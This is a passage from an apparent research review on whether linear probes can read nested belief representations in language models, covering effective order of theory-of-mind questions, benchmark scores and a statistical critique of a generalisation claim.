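| What the probe reads | Where | Likely result on second-order beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| The colour | At the colour word | It still works |
| Whether the model is about to report a belief | At the end of the question | It may fail |
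| Whose belief the question concerns | At the end of the question | It may fail or name only one of the two people |

The first prediction follows from the shared slot, and the second from the separate routers. In Qwen2.5-14B, the routers' most similar directions were about 70 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.34), so a probe along the first-order router would pick up little of the second-order one. But a probe might still transfer for an unrelated reason, such as detecting the word "thinks".

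The third prediction is the least certain, because no router experiment has changed whose belief the question is about. The transfer that seems most likely is also the least useful. In the extended cup story, a colour probe would correctly read yellow at the word "yellow", but its output would not show that this is what Anna thinks Ben believes.

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* comes closest to a direct test. It trained linear probes for second-order beliefs on the attention heads of two models that process video. In its animations, a yellow agent sees a white agent enter a red room and then goes into a green room. The white agent later moves to a purple room. White's belief about where Yellow thinks White is depends on whether White sees that the green door is open. In some versions, the door opens or closes at the moment White looks, so White is wrong about what Yellow believes.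 Unlike the texts about Ben and the cup, these versions separate the nested belief from Yellow's actual belief.

The researchers trained separate probes for first-order and second-order beliefs and don't report testing either probe on the other kind of belief. In their examples, the question is always what White thinks Yellow believes, so a probe doesn't have to distinguish this from what Yellow thinks White believes. The printed answers to the two examples in which White is right appear to be swapped. People answered such questions almost perfectly, so the mistake may be only in the printed examples.

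Steering the models along the probes' directions made them more likely to answer both second-order belief questions about a pair of stories correctly. LLaVA-Next-Video went from 0.2 to 10.2 percent of pairs, and Qwen2-VL from 15.4 to 24.2 percent. A model that guessed each answer independently would get 25 percent, so the gains are weak evidence that these directions represent beliefs about beliefs.

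### How many layers does a question need?

The questions that supply a probe's labels limit what it can show about nested beliefs. For example, a question might ask, "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four people saw the cake's last move and know that the others saw it too, the answer is the cake's location. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that counting the names in a question can overstate its difficulty.

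They propose a measure called effective order. For a chain of k names, take the first name, then the first two, and so on up to the whole chain. For each of these shorter chains, find the latest event in the story that settles the belief. If s_j is the event that settles the chain of the first j names, the effective order is the number of different events:

r = |{s₁, s₂, …, s_k}|

In the cake example r is 1, although the question has four layers. A question has full effective order if r = k.

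The following events give a question about Anna and Ben full effective order:

| Event | Who sees it |
|---|---|
| Carla paints the cup blue | Anna and Ben, together |
| Carla paints it red | Anna, while Ben secretly watches her and the cup through a window |
| Carla paints it yellow | Ben only, after Anna has left |

Anna believes the cup is red because of the second event. She doesn't know that Ben saw that event, so she thinks he believes the cup is blue because of the first. Different events determine the two chains, so r = 2. Ben actually believes the cup is yellow, and he thinks Anna believes it is red. Blue is therefore correct only for what Anna thinks Ben believes. If Anna and Ben had openly watched all three events together, the last event would determine all of these beliefs, and a model could answer correctly by giving the cup's real colour.

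You and colleagues calculated the effective order of the most deeply nested questions in three popular tests:

| Test | Layers in the question | Average effective order | Full effective order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1.36 | 36.2 |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 1.07 | 6.6 |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 2.07 | 2.5 |

In 85 percent of the Hi-ToM questions with four layers of belief, the right answer matched either the answer for a shorter chain of beliefs or the object's real location. A probe could therefore match most of these labels without tracking the fourth layer of belief.

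Full effective order doesn't remove this problem entirely, because two different events can lead to the same answer. You and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with full effective order and added control questions for which simpler reasoning would suffice. These are the accuracies on the main questions, in percent:

| | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
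| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Average of four commercial models | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| People | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

The figures for people come from 20 participants who answered questions about three stories and couldn't reread them, so they aren't a fair comparison with the models.

The models answered without extended reasoning. With reasoning switched on, their average rose to 60.5 percent for four layers and 57.9 percent for five. Scores also depended on the answer format. On the story versions of these questions, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35.2 percent when it had to write its own answer and 89.2 percent when it could choose from seven options. The low scores therefore understate what some models can work out, but they are still relevant to probes, because a probe applied before the model has reasoned may miss a belief it works out only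 later.

### Where the wrong answers come from

You and colleagues also examined how two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, answer such questions directly. They blocked attention from the question and answer to one paragraph of the story at a time, then measured how much the log-probability of the model's answer fell. For correct answers, blocking the paragraph that settles the full chain lowered the log-probability by 16.7 nats in Gemma and 12.1 in Qwen. A drop of 12 nats makes an answer more than 100,000 times less likely. Blocking a paragraph that settles only a shorter chain caused an average drop of 0.5 nats or less.

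Many wrong answers would have been correct for a shorter chain, including 75 percent of Gemma's errors on four-layer questions and 50 percent of Qwen's. For these errors, the paragraph for the shorter chain usually affected the answer most, and hiding the one for the full chain had almost no effect. On two-layer questions, most wrong answers were the inner person's own belief. In the story about the window, a model making this error would answer yellow, as if the question were only about Ben.

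These errors affect how we should score a probe. For some nested questions, the correct answer differs from the real state, from the answers for shorter chains, and from what the first or last person named believes. Both models answered only 10 percent of these questions correctly, so a probe that read exactly the belief the model uses would also score about 10 percent if we graded it against the story.

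Another experiment, by You et al., bears on whether nested codes have separate parts. They took pairs of three-layer questions that differed in one name and copied activations between them. Information about the changed name mostly moved from that name to the final token without passing through the other names. The final token might therefore hold each person's place in the chain separately, which would let a probe learn one readout for each place. They caution that the model may also have intermediate representations of nested beliefs that the experiment did not detect.

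### Small networks trained only on first-order beliefs

Wang and Wang (2025) report in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* that networks learned to handle nested beliefs from first-order beliefs alone. They trained small transformers from scratch on about a million first-order questions in each setting, then tested them on second-order and third-order questions. Such generalization would be a reason to expect some shared structure for a probe to read.

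In Wang and Wang's stories, four to six characters leave a room one after another. Each may move an object to another container on the way out, and everyone still in the room sees where it goes. With three containers, the main network scored between 55.8 and 78.7 percent on second-order questions, where random guessing would score 33.3 percent. They conclude that the network generalised spontaneously.

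Choosing at random among the containers is too weak a baseline, because the right answer is always one of two first-order beliefs, and the network has already learned to work out both. In the stories, the right answer for what Anna thinks Ben believes is Ben's actual belief if she saw him leave, and her own belief if she didn't.

With three equally likely containers, Anna's and Ben's beliefs match a third of the time. A network that picks one of the two beliefs at random is right in all of these cases and in half of the others:

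1/3 + (2/3)(1/2) = 66.7 percent

A network that always gives the first-named person's own belief scores

1 − (2/3)p

where p is the share of questions in which the first person saw the second leave. If questions are equally likely to name any two characters, p follows from the number of characters and the number of pairs in which one saw the other leave. This gives the last column:

| Characters | Pairs with a witness | Network's accuracy (%) | Random choice of the two beliefs (%) | Always the first person's belief (%) |
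|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 78.7 | 66.7 | 77.8 |
| 5 | 7 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 76.7 |
| 5 | 8 | 62.3 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| 6 | 7 | 65.9 | 66.7 | 84.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 61.9 | 66.7 | 82.2 |
| 6 | 9 | 55.8 | 66.7 | 80.0 |

The network's average is 65.8 percent, about what choosing randomly between the two beliefs would give. In five of the six settings, it would have done better by ignoring the second name.

Wang and Wang also found that accuracy fell more from first to second order than from second to third, which they compare with human development. Random choice produces the same pattern, since it would score 66.7 percent with two people's beliefs to choose from and 55.6 percent with three. The network averaged about 58 percent on third-order questions.

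Networks with about a billion parameters scored above 80 percent on both first-order and second-order questions, so they may have learned part of the rule. But a network could score about as well on second-order questions by always giving the first person's belief. A better test would use only stories in which the two people's beliefs differ, and would report separate scores for stories where the first person saw the second leave and stories where the first person did not. A network that had learned the rule would do well on both kinds of story.

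### Computing the nesting outside the model

A researcher could also calculate nested beliefs from simpler information instead of probing for them directly. *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026) trains a network to read a story and output who saw each event. Fixed logical rules then use this output to answer questions about beliefs nested up to four layers deep. The network never sees nested beliefs in training and doesn't have to learn how to nest them.

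You et al. tried something similar with existing language models. The model first lists the events and who knew about them, and a program then works out the nested beliefs. This method averaged 70.3 percent accuracy on four-layer questions, compared with 48.3 percent for the best of three other prompting methods. When the researchers supplied correct records for a sample of 90 questions, the program answered them all correctly, so its errors on that sample came from the model's records.

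Probes could supply such records if they could read who saw what, but a plain list of witnesses isn't enough. Anna and Ben both saw Carla paint the cup red, so a program with only that list would conclude that Anna thinks Ben saw it too. It would answer red or yellow instead of blue, depending on whom it counted as a witness to the last event. You and colleagues' method scored 23.5 percentage points lower when plain lists replaced ordered records. The probes would therefore have to distinguish "Ben saw Anna watching" from "Anna saw Ben watching", which again requires binding two names in the right order.
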